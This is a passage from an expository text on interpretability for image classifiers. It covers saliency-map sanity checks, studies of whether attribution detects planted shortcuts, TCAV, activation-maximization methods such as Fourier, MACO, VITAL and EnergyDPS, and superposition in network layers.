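Some of these maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why for a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter w across an image, cuts off the responses at zero and adds them up to get the output S. The gradient for the pixel at (i, j) is

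∂S/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl, with k and l running from −1 to 1

Here a is 1 where the filter's response is above zero and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, nearby values of a are the same, so the gradient doesn't vary from pixel to pixel. They differ at an edge, so the edge stands out in the map even if w is random. People may then take the outline of the animal as a sign that the network has recognized it.

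An attribution map that changes when the network changes can still be useless for finding a particular fault. So in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault and examined maps from up to about fifteen attribution methods. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps from one of three methods, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for a sound model were 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods.

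| Planted fault | Saliency maps | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| The background gives away the class | Highlighted the background | Unsure: medians of 2, 2 and 3 |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Looked much the same as with correct labels | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Random weights near the output | Didn't change for several methods | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
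| Images unlike the training data | Often looked similar to maps from a suitable network | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

Attribution should be best at revealing the first fault. In the test of the maps, every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, and the network could classify backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy. The maps did highlight the background, and most testers who saw them noticed that the highlighting wasn't what they had expected, but some still recommended the model. For the other faults, testers mostly relied on the network's wrong breed names. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because people can judge dog breeds for themselves, which they couldn't do for an unfamiliar medical task.

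Those experiments also assumed that somebody had thought to look at the background. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the engineer doesn't know what the shortcut is. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as healthy if the figure was below 10%.

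They then compared each saliency map for an image with the tag to an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical. A useful method should score high for the faulty network and low for the healthy one, which ignores the tag.

| Method | Hands, faulty | Hands, healthy | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
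| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods mark the tag when a network relies on it, but they mark it almost as strongly when the network doesn't. On the dog photographs, the gradient's score was even slightly higher for the healthy network. So an engineer who sees a bright tag in the map can't conclude much from it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

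The results were more ambiguous for images without the tag. For the first three methods, maps from the faulty and healthy networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, which is fairly weak by the rule of thumb that Adebayo and colleagues use. The maps differed, but an engineer who has only the faulty network can't make that comparison.

In a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, no type of explanation led participants to clearly reject the faulty model. With the warning, only those who used TCAV, which measures how much a named concept matters to a network, clearly rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2. Participants with saliency maps gave it a median rating of 3 with or without the warning.

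### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion in *Feature salience* (2026). They trained three sets of networks to tell cats from dogs. In the first set's training data, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the second set's data, half of each had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. The third set's data had no watermarks. The first set learned to rely on the watermark. These networks scored a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on photographs watermarked in similar proportions, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

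They then tested five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. When a photograph had a watermark, the watermarked area received roughly twice the average importance in all three sets of networks. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The highest scores came from the networks trained without watermarks.

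The watermark clearly affected those networks' outputs, since their performance fell from 90% to 85% on photographs where it was more common on dogs. A bright watermark in an attribution map may therefore be a fair indication of which pixels influenced an output. But it is a poor guide to whether the network learned a shortcut in training, which an engineer needs to know before repairing anything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains the failures of attribution in general this way, as the result of using a method for a question it wasn't designed to answer. That doesn't explain all of the results, however. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, some methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, although the networks performed about as well as before.

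An experiment in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) had a more favourable result. A network learned from car images that all had a white square of 5 × 5 pixels in the top-left corner. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the map fell on it 96% of the time for a gradient map and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the brightest point still fell in that corner 56% and 92% of the time. A map that is brightest in an empty corner would make most engineers suspicious, even if they didn't know about the square. This is an easy case, because the square was always in the same place. Still, neither Clark and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues in their 2022 study tested Grad-CAM, so their results may not apply to it.

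### The defence of attribution

Grad-CAM is an example of a more general reply, which is that attribution doesn't have to stop at the pixels. It takes the channels A_k of the last convolutional layer and averages the gradient of the class score S over all Z positions of each channel. This gives the channel a weight, and the map is the weighted sum of the channels, cut off at zero:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_i Σ_j ∂S/∂A_k(i, j)

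map(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j))

The weights α_k are already an attribution to hidden units. Attribution can in principle start and end at any layer, which largely answers the objection that it ignores the inside of the network. But the scores still apply to only one input, and they are assigned to channels that nobody has labeled.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) addresses both problems. The user chooses a concept, such as "striped", and collects some pictures of it. About 30 were enough in some of Kim and colleagues' experiments. The network processes these pictures and a set of random ones, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations at one layer. The direction perpendicular to the boundary between the groups, v, represents "striped" at that layer.

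The next step is to measure how the score h for a class such as "zebra" changes when the activations f(x) of a photograph x move a little in this direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

If a layer had two units, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a "striped" direction of (0.8, 0.6), S(x) would be 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. Because this is positive, more stripes would raise the zebra score for this photograph. The TCAV score is the share of all zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. Unlike a saliency map, it describes a whole class and measures sensitivity to a concept named in advance.

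Any set of pictures, even a random one, gives some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. In two widely used classifiers, they found that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, as one would expect, and that Siberian huskies mattered for dogsleds.

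TCAV also did comparatively well in the 2022 study. It detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, and it rarely flagged a healthy network as faulty. But it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only for other, legitimate concepts, TCAV gave similar results for faulty and healthy networks, so a user has to suspect a shortcut before TCAV can confirm it.

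Other defenders dispute the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of randomizing the weights depends on the task. If each image contains two objects and only one determines the label, guided backpropagation highlights the right one, and its map differs from a random network's. With a single object on a plain background, a map has little else to highlight. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies directly to the work on unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation and concludes that some may detect such shortcuts after all.

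Newer methods also pass the original check. The maps in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) look less and less like the originals as more layers are randomized, and those of the image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also change strongly. But passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, and an engineer needs much more than that. The plain gradient passed the check in 2018, yet in 2022 it highlighted the tag on dog photographs for a network that ignored the tag.

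A more promising approach combines maps from many images, so the result no longer describes a single input. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by their average importance and compares the rankings across three networks. This method located shortcuts in chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces. Comparing networks partly addresses the problem that Clark and colleagues found, since something merely conspicuous should stand out for all of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also audits networks by looking for patterns across many maps, because a network may rely on different shortcuts in different images.

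### Goals that need both

Even a reliable attribution map shows only which part of an image a network uses, not what it detects there. An auditor might learn that a network for chest X-rays depends on the upper left corner, where there could be a tag, the edge of the film or part of a shoulder. Attribution to hidden units can narrow this down to a few channels, and visualization can then suggest what those channels respond to. By using attribution first, the auditor doesn't have to guess the shortcut in advance, as TCAV requires, or look through pictures of thousands of channels.

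Attribution can also help visualization. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, but the photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Attribution from the unit back to the pixels can show which it is for this photograph, as it did for the channel that Zeiler and Fergus traced to grass. Activation maximization can then test whether the answer holds in general, because it can produce an image of a bird without a branch.

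TCAV also needs visualization, since a direction may not mean what the user intended. Kim and colleagues applied activation maximization to their directions and got recognizable patterns for corgis and knitted fabric. They also sorted pictures by how well they matched a direction. Among pictures of stripes, the best matches for "CEO" were pinstripes, and among pictures of neckties, the best matches for "model women" all showed women. Sorting like this can reveal a bias in the example pictures that might otherwise be mistaken for a bias in the network.

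To repair a fault, the engineer also needs to intervene on the network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets out three requirements for a testable claim about a fault: a stable unit or direction, a prediction of what changing it will do, and a clear criterion for success. The claim "This channel detects the hospital tag, and switching it off will stop the network from using the tag" meets these requirements. Visualization provides the first half of the claim, and attribution is a quick way to choose the channel, but the engineer has to switch the channel off to find out whether the claim is true.

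## How is an image made that shows what a unit responds to?

An engineer who suspects that a channel detects hospital tags can use activation maximization to make an image that activates the channel as strongly as possible. If a(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the method looks for

x* = argmax_x [a(x) − R(x)]

Here argmax_x means the image for which the quantity in brackets is highest, and R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural. The search has four steps:

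1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and use backpropagation to compute how fast a(x) − R(x) changes with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small distance in the direction that increases a(x) − R(x).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually hundreds or thousands of times.

This procedure, gradient ascent, climbs from wherever it starts, so it may end at a nearby peak that isn't the highest one.

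### From one layer to many

Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights 3 and 4, so that a(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2. Larger inputs could increase the activation without limit, so we restrict (x_1, x_2) to a length of at most 1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. From (1, 0), where the activation is 3, a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4). Scaling this back to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of about 4.04. Further steps approach (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 3 · 0.6 + 4 · 0.8 = 5, the highest possible.

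The best input, (0.6, 0.8), is the weights divided by 5. For a first-layer unit in an image network, activation maximization therefore returns the unit's filter (its grid of weights), which we could display directly. Replacing the limit on length with the penalty R(x) = 2.5 · (x_1² + x_2²) gives the same best input.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced the method for deeper layers in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. The gradient of a second-layer unit is a weighted sum of the filters of the active first-layer units. Since different images activate different units, the gradient changes as the image changes, and the unit's response may have several peaks. Each further layer adds more units that change the gradient by turning on or off. For example, a second-layer unit that computes relu(3x_1 + 4x_2) + relu(−3x_1 − 4x_2) responds equally to a pattern and its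 negative. It reaches 5 at both (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the starting point determines which one the search finds.

Erhan and colleagues were surprised to find mostly one peak per unit. They trained small networks on handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and patches of natural images (12 × 12 pixels), then searched from nine random starting images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even in the third layer. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, however, the search no longer led to a single pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked because the smaller images were so simple. For comparison, InceptionV1 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels.

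### Why the plain method produces noise

On a large image classifier, a search without a penalty usually produces fine-grained noise. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows one such image, which an ImageNet classifier labels "bell pepper" although no person would recognize anything in it.

Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. Suppose the activation changes by 0.01 for each unit of change in any one of InceptionV1's 150,528 input numbers. Shifting every number by 0.01 in the right direction then raises the activation by about 15, even if the shifts don't form a shape.

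The gradient also often contains strong fine patterns, whereas natural images consist mostly of coarse ones, according to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025). *Feature Visualization* traces some of these fine patterns to layers that skip positions or summarize small blocks of positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but adds that nobody fully understands these patterns.

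Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The unit does respond to the noise, but the noise reveals little about how the unit behaves on photographs.

### Constraining the search

*Feature Visualization* arranges methods for making these images by how strongly they constrain the result, from no constraint to searching through real photographs. A weakly constrained image may be a pattern that never occurs in practice, while a strongly constrained one looks realistic but may contain things that merely accompany what the unit detects.

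A common weak constraint is total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. One version adds up the squared differences, so a row of six pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 5. The penalty is 1 for a single sharp edge (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and 0.2 for an even ramp from 0 to 1 across six pixels. Total variation therefore suppresses noisy stripes, but it also blurs real edges and fine textures, because a ramp has a lower penalty than an edge. Blurring the image slightly at every step has the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces the problem somewhat.

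Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that the search maximizes the average activation over many versions of it. This favors shapes like a dog's ear, which stay recognizable after a small shift, over patterns like a pixel-level checkerboard, which a one-pixel shift turns into its negative. In the recipe from *Feature Visualization*, each of 2,560 steps shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Penalties and random transformations are still used together, for example in *SALVE* (2025), which applies them to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

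Random transformations lower the activation that the image reaches. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, measured this on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, which is a network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between all of them. The images reached a class score of 12.4 without random transformations and only 3.22 with them.

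A third option is to have the search adjust waves instead of pixels, which is called working in the Fourier basis. This is possible because any image is a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine. In photographs the coarse waves are much stronger, and rescaling the waves to equal strength makes the coarse ones easier to change.

An image with two pixels shows the effect. We can write the pixels as x_1 = 3s + d and x_2 = 3s − d, where s sets the shared brightness and d the contrast between them. Suppose the gradient for the pixels is (3, −2). A step of 0.01 times this gradient changes the pixels by 0.03 and −0.02, which mostly adds contrast. The gradient for (s, d) is (3, 5), so the same step size changes s by 0.03 and d by 0.05. This changes the pixels by 0.14 and 0.04, so both get brighter. Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise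 and fall together. Removing these links between pixels and between colours is called decorrelation.

Decorrelation changes the path the search takes but leaves the maxima where they are. The path still affects the picture because the search usually stops long before it reaches a maximum. *Feature Visualization* reports that decorrelation gives better pictures in fewer steps, but leaves open whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to different maxima. Either way, the picture depends partly on when the search stops.

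Zhu and Cangelosi used the Fourier basis on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear outlines. The comparison was made by eye.

### Borrowing a second network's idea of a photograph

The strongest constraint on a synthetic image is a learned prior, a second network that has learned what photographs look like. In one method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a generator network G turns a list of 4,096 numbers, h, into an image. The search then adjusts h instead of the pixels:

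h* = argmax_h [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

Because the generator G has learned to draw realistic images, the results have natural colours and contain whole objects, whereas earlier methods scattered pieces of a bell pepper across the image. However, it is hard to tell whether a detail comes from G or from the network being studied. If the picture shows a dog with a collar, the unit may respond to collars, or G may tend to draw dogs with collars. Nguyen and colleagues found that G could also draw blurry, cut-up and wrongly coloured images, which they offered as evidence that it doesn't make everything look natural.

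Newer priors are diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a diffusion model's text prompt until the generated images activate the chosen units. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, avoid a separate search for each image. They train a network to arrange compressed descriptions of photographs so that those with high and low activations form two separate clusters. Moving a photograph's description towards the high or low cluster and generating a new image from it should raise or lower the activation.

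Zhao and Wang tested this method on units of an artificial network and on regions of the human visual cortex. Compared with an earlier diffusion method, it raised activity more in three of seven brain regions and less in three others, and its images were closer to real photographs for all seven. A model of the brain predicted these responses, and nobody has yet shown the images to a person in a scanner.

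### Real photographs as an alternative

Dataset examples are at the far end of the range and are always realistic. They can also include photographs that activate the unit only weakly, which activation maximization doesn't normally provide.

The main argument against relying on the photographs that most activate a unit is that they don't separate what causes the activation from what merely appears with it. For unit 6 of mixed4a, the top photographs suggest a baseball detector, but the optimized image suggests stripes. *Feature Visualization* gives two similar cases from the same layer: a unit for animal faces that may detect snouts, and one for clouds that may detect any fluffy texture. A search that starts from noise need not produce a whole baseball if stripes are enough to activate the unit.

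This argument is most convincing when the constraints are weak. A learned prior reintroduces the correlates, because a network that learns to generate photographs also learns which things appear together. Even without a learned prior, an optimized image shows only that a pattern is sufficient for a high activation, and the unit may respond to something else in ordinary photographs.

Photographs can be particularly misleading for vision transformers, because the patch where a feature is most active has already received information from the rest of the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) used attribution to trace a feature's activation back to the patches that caused it. One feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose. Inserting only the patches chosen by attribution into an image restored the activation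 better than inserting only those where the feature was most active.

In practice, dataset examples and optimized images work well as checks on each other, especially since optimized images did not help people predict a unit's behaviour any better than dataset examples did in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

### Several pictures of one unit

A single optimized image can also make a unit seem more specialized than it is. For example, channel 143 of mixed4a, the fur detector, at first seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads. Restarting the optimization from different noise often produces much the same image, as Erhan and colleagues found.

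*Feature Visualization* therefore makes several images at once and adds a diversity term, which rewards them for being different. For each image, it computes a table G, called a Gram matrix, that records how strongly every pair of channels i and j is active in the same places:

G_ij = Σ_(u,v) a_i(u, v) · a_j(u, v)

The sum runs over all positions (u, v) in a layer. The diversity term is minus the total similarity between the tables of different images p and q:

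D = − Σ_p Σ_(q≠p) (G_p · G_q) / (‖G_p‖ · ‖G_q‖)

Because G sums over all positions, moving an eye to another corner barely changes it, but replacing the eye with plain fur does change it. The search maximizes D together with the unit's activation. For channel 143, the first image had two eyes and only downward-curving edges. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, so the common theme was fur.

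By pushing the images to differ, the term can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes, and there is no obvious rule for how different the images should be. Sometimes the variety does reflect what the unit responds to, and the images have no common theme. For unit 55 of mixed4e, they show cats, foxes and cars, so the unit is polysemantic.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used real photographs as the source of variety instead. They sorted the training images of a class into ten groups by their hidden representations, averaged 15 images from the middle of each group, and started a separate search from each average. For "grocery store", this produced rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the car park. The network's top labels for two of the produce images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second.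 The method separates the different things a unit responds to more cleanly than a diversity term does, but it can find only those that appear in the training images.

### From old networks to vision transformers

The 2017 recipe works well on InceptionV1 but often fails on newer networks. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues used total variation, random shifts, colour changes and added noise on 38 vision transformers. This method produced readable images for units in the feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately, but only fine noise for the values that control how patches exchange information. They attribute the difference to the number of units, because their main network has 3,072 units per patch in a feed-forward layer but only 768 elsewhere, where it has to pack more features into each unit.

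In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared Fourier images for the output classes of a vision transformer with real photographs and found that the Fourier images had far too much fine detail. Their method, MACO, prevents this. Each wave in an image has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position), and MACO sets every magnitude to its average over real photographs and lets the search change only the phases. This suits human viewers, who recognize objects mainly by phase. MACO also needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

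Fel and colleagues made 500 images with each method, each for a different class. In the network's intermediate layers, they measured how far the images were from real photographs of the same class. They also measured how often six other classifiers recognized each image's class.

| Network | Distance, Fourier | Distance, MACO | Recognized, Fourier | Recognized, MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,815 | 1,473 | 25–61% | 64–96% |
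| ViT | 1,817 | 1,097 | 25–62% | 48–84% |
| ResNetV2 (convolutional) | 1,837 | 1,248 | 20–64% | 82–97% |

MACO's images are more recognizable, but an image that other classifiers recognize as a shark may not show what this network uses to identify sharks. Fel and colleagues also warn that a network may rely on patterns outside the natural range of magnitudes, which MACO can't draw.

### Matching photographs instead of maximizing

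In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) collect reference photographs, either from a class or from those that strongly activate a hidden unit, and look for an image whose activations have the same distribution in each channel as those of the photographs. This replaces the goal of maximizing the activation, which they argue causes the repeated eyes and ears in many images because each additional ear raises the activation further.

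The search compares two distributions by sorting both lists of activations and averaging the squared differences between values in the same position. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 0 and 1 in the new image and 2, 3 and 0 in a reference photograph. Sorted, they are 0, 1, 5 and 0, 2, 3, so the mismatch is (0 + 1 + 4) / 3, or about 1.67. To reduce the mismatch, the search lowers the 5 towards 3, whereas activation maximization might have pushed it higher.

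For hidden units, VITAL also weights each activation by an attribution score that measures its effect on the unit. Without this weighting, the image for a beak detector might include grass because the reference photographs of birds include it.

Görgün and colleagues checked how often CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, recognized the intended class. The first column gives CLIP's accuracy on real photographs.

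| Network | Photographs | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69% | 7% | 13% | 67% |
| ConvNeXt | 66% | 3% | 7% | 64% |
| DenseNet121 | 71% | 5% | 9% | 59% |
| ViT-L-16 | 65% | 2% | 4% | 68% |
| ViT-L-32 | 66% | 10% | 18% | 56% |

MACO does much worse here than in its own evaluation, though the two evaluations used different networks and a different judge. Even ViT-L-16, the network being visualized, assigned only 44% of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with almost 100% of VITAL's. But an image isn't necessarily readable just because the network assigns it to the intended class. Images from an older method, DeepInversion, scored 100% on ResNet50, the network they were made from, but only 30% with CLIP.

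VITAL's scores should also be interpreted cautiously. To visualize a class, VITAL uses reference photographs chosen by the dataset's labels, so they show the class whether or not the network has learned it properly. An image that copies their statistics will tend to look right, which puts VITAL close to the dataset end of the range. If a network identified sharks by the blue water around them, VITAL could still produce a good picture of a shark, which would hide the fault. The attribution weights should reduce this risk, but the CLIP scores don't measure whether they do.

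### Describing a feature with a distribution

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) question the search for a single best image. Maximizing a(x) − R(x) is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − R(x)), but the most probable outcome can be very atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, even though that sequence will almost never occur.

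They propose to describe a feature by how it changes the distribution of natural images, p(x). Among all distributions with a required average activation, they choose the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · a(x)) / Z

where β is larger if the required activation is higher, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

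Suppose 90% of images don't activate a feature, 9% show dog fur and activate it at 2, and 1% show a furry-looking spoon and activate it at 3. With β = 1, the shares become 51%, 38% and 11%. With β = 2, they are 9%, 50% and 41%. The mixture changes smoothly with β, and both triggers stay visible. Selecting photographs with a cut-off changes the mixture more abruptly. A cut-off at 1 gives 90% fur and 10% spoons, while a cut-off at 2.5 gives only spoons.

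The EnergyDPS method draws images from q, using a diffusion model as a stand-in for p. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished image, and EnergyDPS computes the gradient of the feature's activation for that prediction and shifts the image slightly in that direction. Unlike *DEXTER*, EnergyDPS needs no text prompt, so it can also depict features that are hard to put into words.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 features of a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent image network. They found the features with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They tuned every method to reach a similar activation, which makes the comparison fairer than most; the average was 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO. On one automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42, and DiffExplainer, a method that steers a diffusion model with prompts, 0.33. On a second measure,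 EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer scored almost the same, at 6.78 and 6.75, while MACO scored 4.49. Six raters, two of them AI models, also found the EnergyDPS images clearer.

These measures give higher scores to images that look good, and a diffusion model is trained to produce such images. The matched activations do show that the realism didn't weaken the response. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural patterns that a network relies on. An engineer looking for that kind of fault may learn more from an uglier image made with weaker constraints.

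## Which parts of a layer should be visualized?

Before visualizing a layer, an engineer has to decide what to treat as a variable. The variable could be a single unit, a random direction, a direction found by some method, or the whole layer.

Visualizing the whole layer is the least useful option for finding a fault. *Feature Visualization* describes the objective behind DeepDream, a method that adjusts an image to increase the sum of the squares of all activations in a layer. For an activation a_j, the gradient of a_j² is 2a_j times the gradient of a_j, so the units that are already most active influence the image most. The resulting image exaggerates whatever the layer responds to in the starting image. It shows roughly what kind of pattern the layer handles, but not which activation to inspect.

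### Units and random directions

Visualizing single units makes sense only if units are more meaningful than other directions in the layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether they are in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched a set of images for the ones that most activated a unit, then for the ones whose activations had the highest values along a random direction. On handwritten digits, the top images for a unit shared some property, such as a round stroke at the bottom, and so did the top images for a random direction. They found the same with photographs and AlexNet, an early image classifier. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in individual units.

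However, they judged the images by eye and did not count how many directions gave a coherent set. The test is also quite easy to pass, because images with high values along any one direction have something in common in their activations and so may well look alike.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a stricter test. They assembled a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared them with the regions labelled with each concept:

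IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them)

If a unit marks 200 pixels, the concept covers 300, and 100 pixels are in both, the score is 100/400, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best score over the whole collection was above 0.04, and they rated a layer by the number of different concepts its units detected.

They then took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places and replaced them with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. The new layer held the same information, because the next layer could undo the rotation and produce the same output. But it detected 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in the number of concepts detected in two networks.

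The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their pixels. The method also misses directions that detect something missing from the list of concepts. These limitations apply to both units and random directions, so the comparison between them is still better evidence than rows of similar-looking images.

*Feature Visualization* reports observations consistent with both results. Random directions often seemed meaningful, but less often than units did. Combinations of units could also be meaningful. For example, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produced a black and white mosaic. But the article reports almost no understanding of how to select meaningful directions.

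Whether single units are a good choice to visualize also depends on the kind of layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition*, as Olah does, that the cut-off at zero makes features more likely to line up with units. This argument applies to convolutional layers and to the feed-forward layers of a transformer, but not to the residual stream, the running total to which each transformer layer adds its result. Someone could rotate the residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get an equivalent network with completely different units. Single units are therefore a sensible starting point in InceptionV1, but there is little reason to expect them to mean anything in the residual stream of a vision transformer.

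### One unit for cats, foxes and cars

Many features don't line up with units, even where they have a reason to. One example is unit 55 of mixed4e, the polysemantic unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. The cats and foxes could both be described as furry animal faces, but no sensible description also covers the cars. The fur detector that responded to a spoon is broad rather than polysemantic, because the spoon looked furry.

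A polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things, makes a trace ambiguous. Suppose the network labels a photograph of a car "fox", and the engineer finds that unit 55 is strongly active. The unit may have responded to the car body, as it usually does, and the fault may be somewhere else. A picture of the unit can also mislead if it blends the things the unit responds to. For one unit in a late layer, Nguyen and colleagues kept getting an image of a yellow dog merged with a bathtub, no matter where the search started.

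If one unit responds to both foxes and cars, the network can still distinguish them if other units respond to only one of the two. The pattern of activation across several units, which is a direction in the layer's activation space, then encodes the distinction.

### How two units can hold three features

Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic units by superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A large layer could therefore represent far more features than it has units, if a little interference between features is acceptable.

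Two units and three features are enough to show the interference. Let the features be fur, wheels and beaks, and give each an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

fur = (1, 0), wheel = (−0.5, 0.87), beak = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are the sum of the arrows for the features present. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations and that feature's arrow, then sets negative results to zero. The dot product of any two different arrows is −0.5, which is the interference between their features.

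| Present | Activations | Fur, wheel, beak before the cut-off | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fur and wheel | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the cut-off removes the interference completely. With two, each is recovered at half strength, and with all three the arrows cancel and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well only for sparse features, which are rarely present. If each feature appears independently in 5% of images, two or more appear together in about 0.7% of images, compared with 50% if each appears in half of the images.

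Neither unit in this example corresponds to a single feature. The first is positive for fur and negative for wheels and beaks, and the second is positive for wheels and negative for beaks. Elhage and colleagues calculate how much of a dimension each feature gets by dividing the squared length of its arrow by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the arrows, including itself. Each feature here gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3, of a dimension, so the three shares add up to the two dimensions available.

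They showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their small networks had to pass made-up features through a narrow layer and recover them, with larger penalties for errors on the more important ones. When the features were usually present, a network with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon interfere positively. A cut-off at zero does not remove positive interference, so the network also learned a negative offset.

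These experiments show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Cammarata hypothesizes that the architecture and weak tools account for most unreadable units in InceptionV1, which is a rival explanation for some of the same observations.

### Directions from labelled pictures

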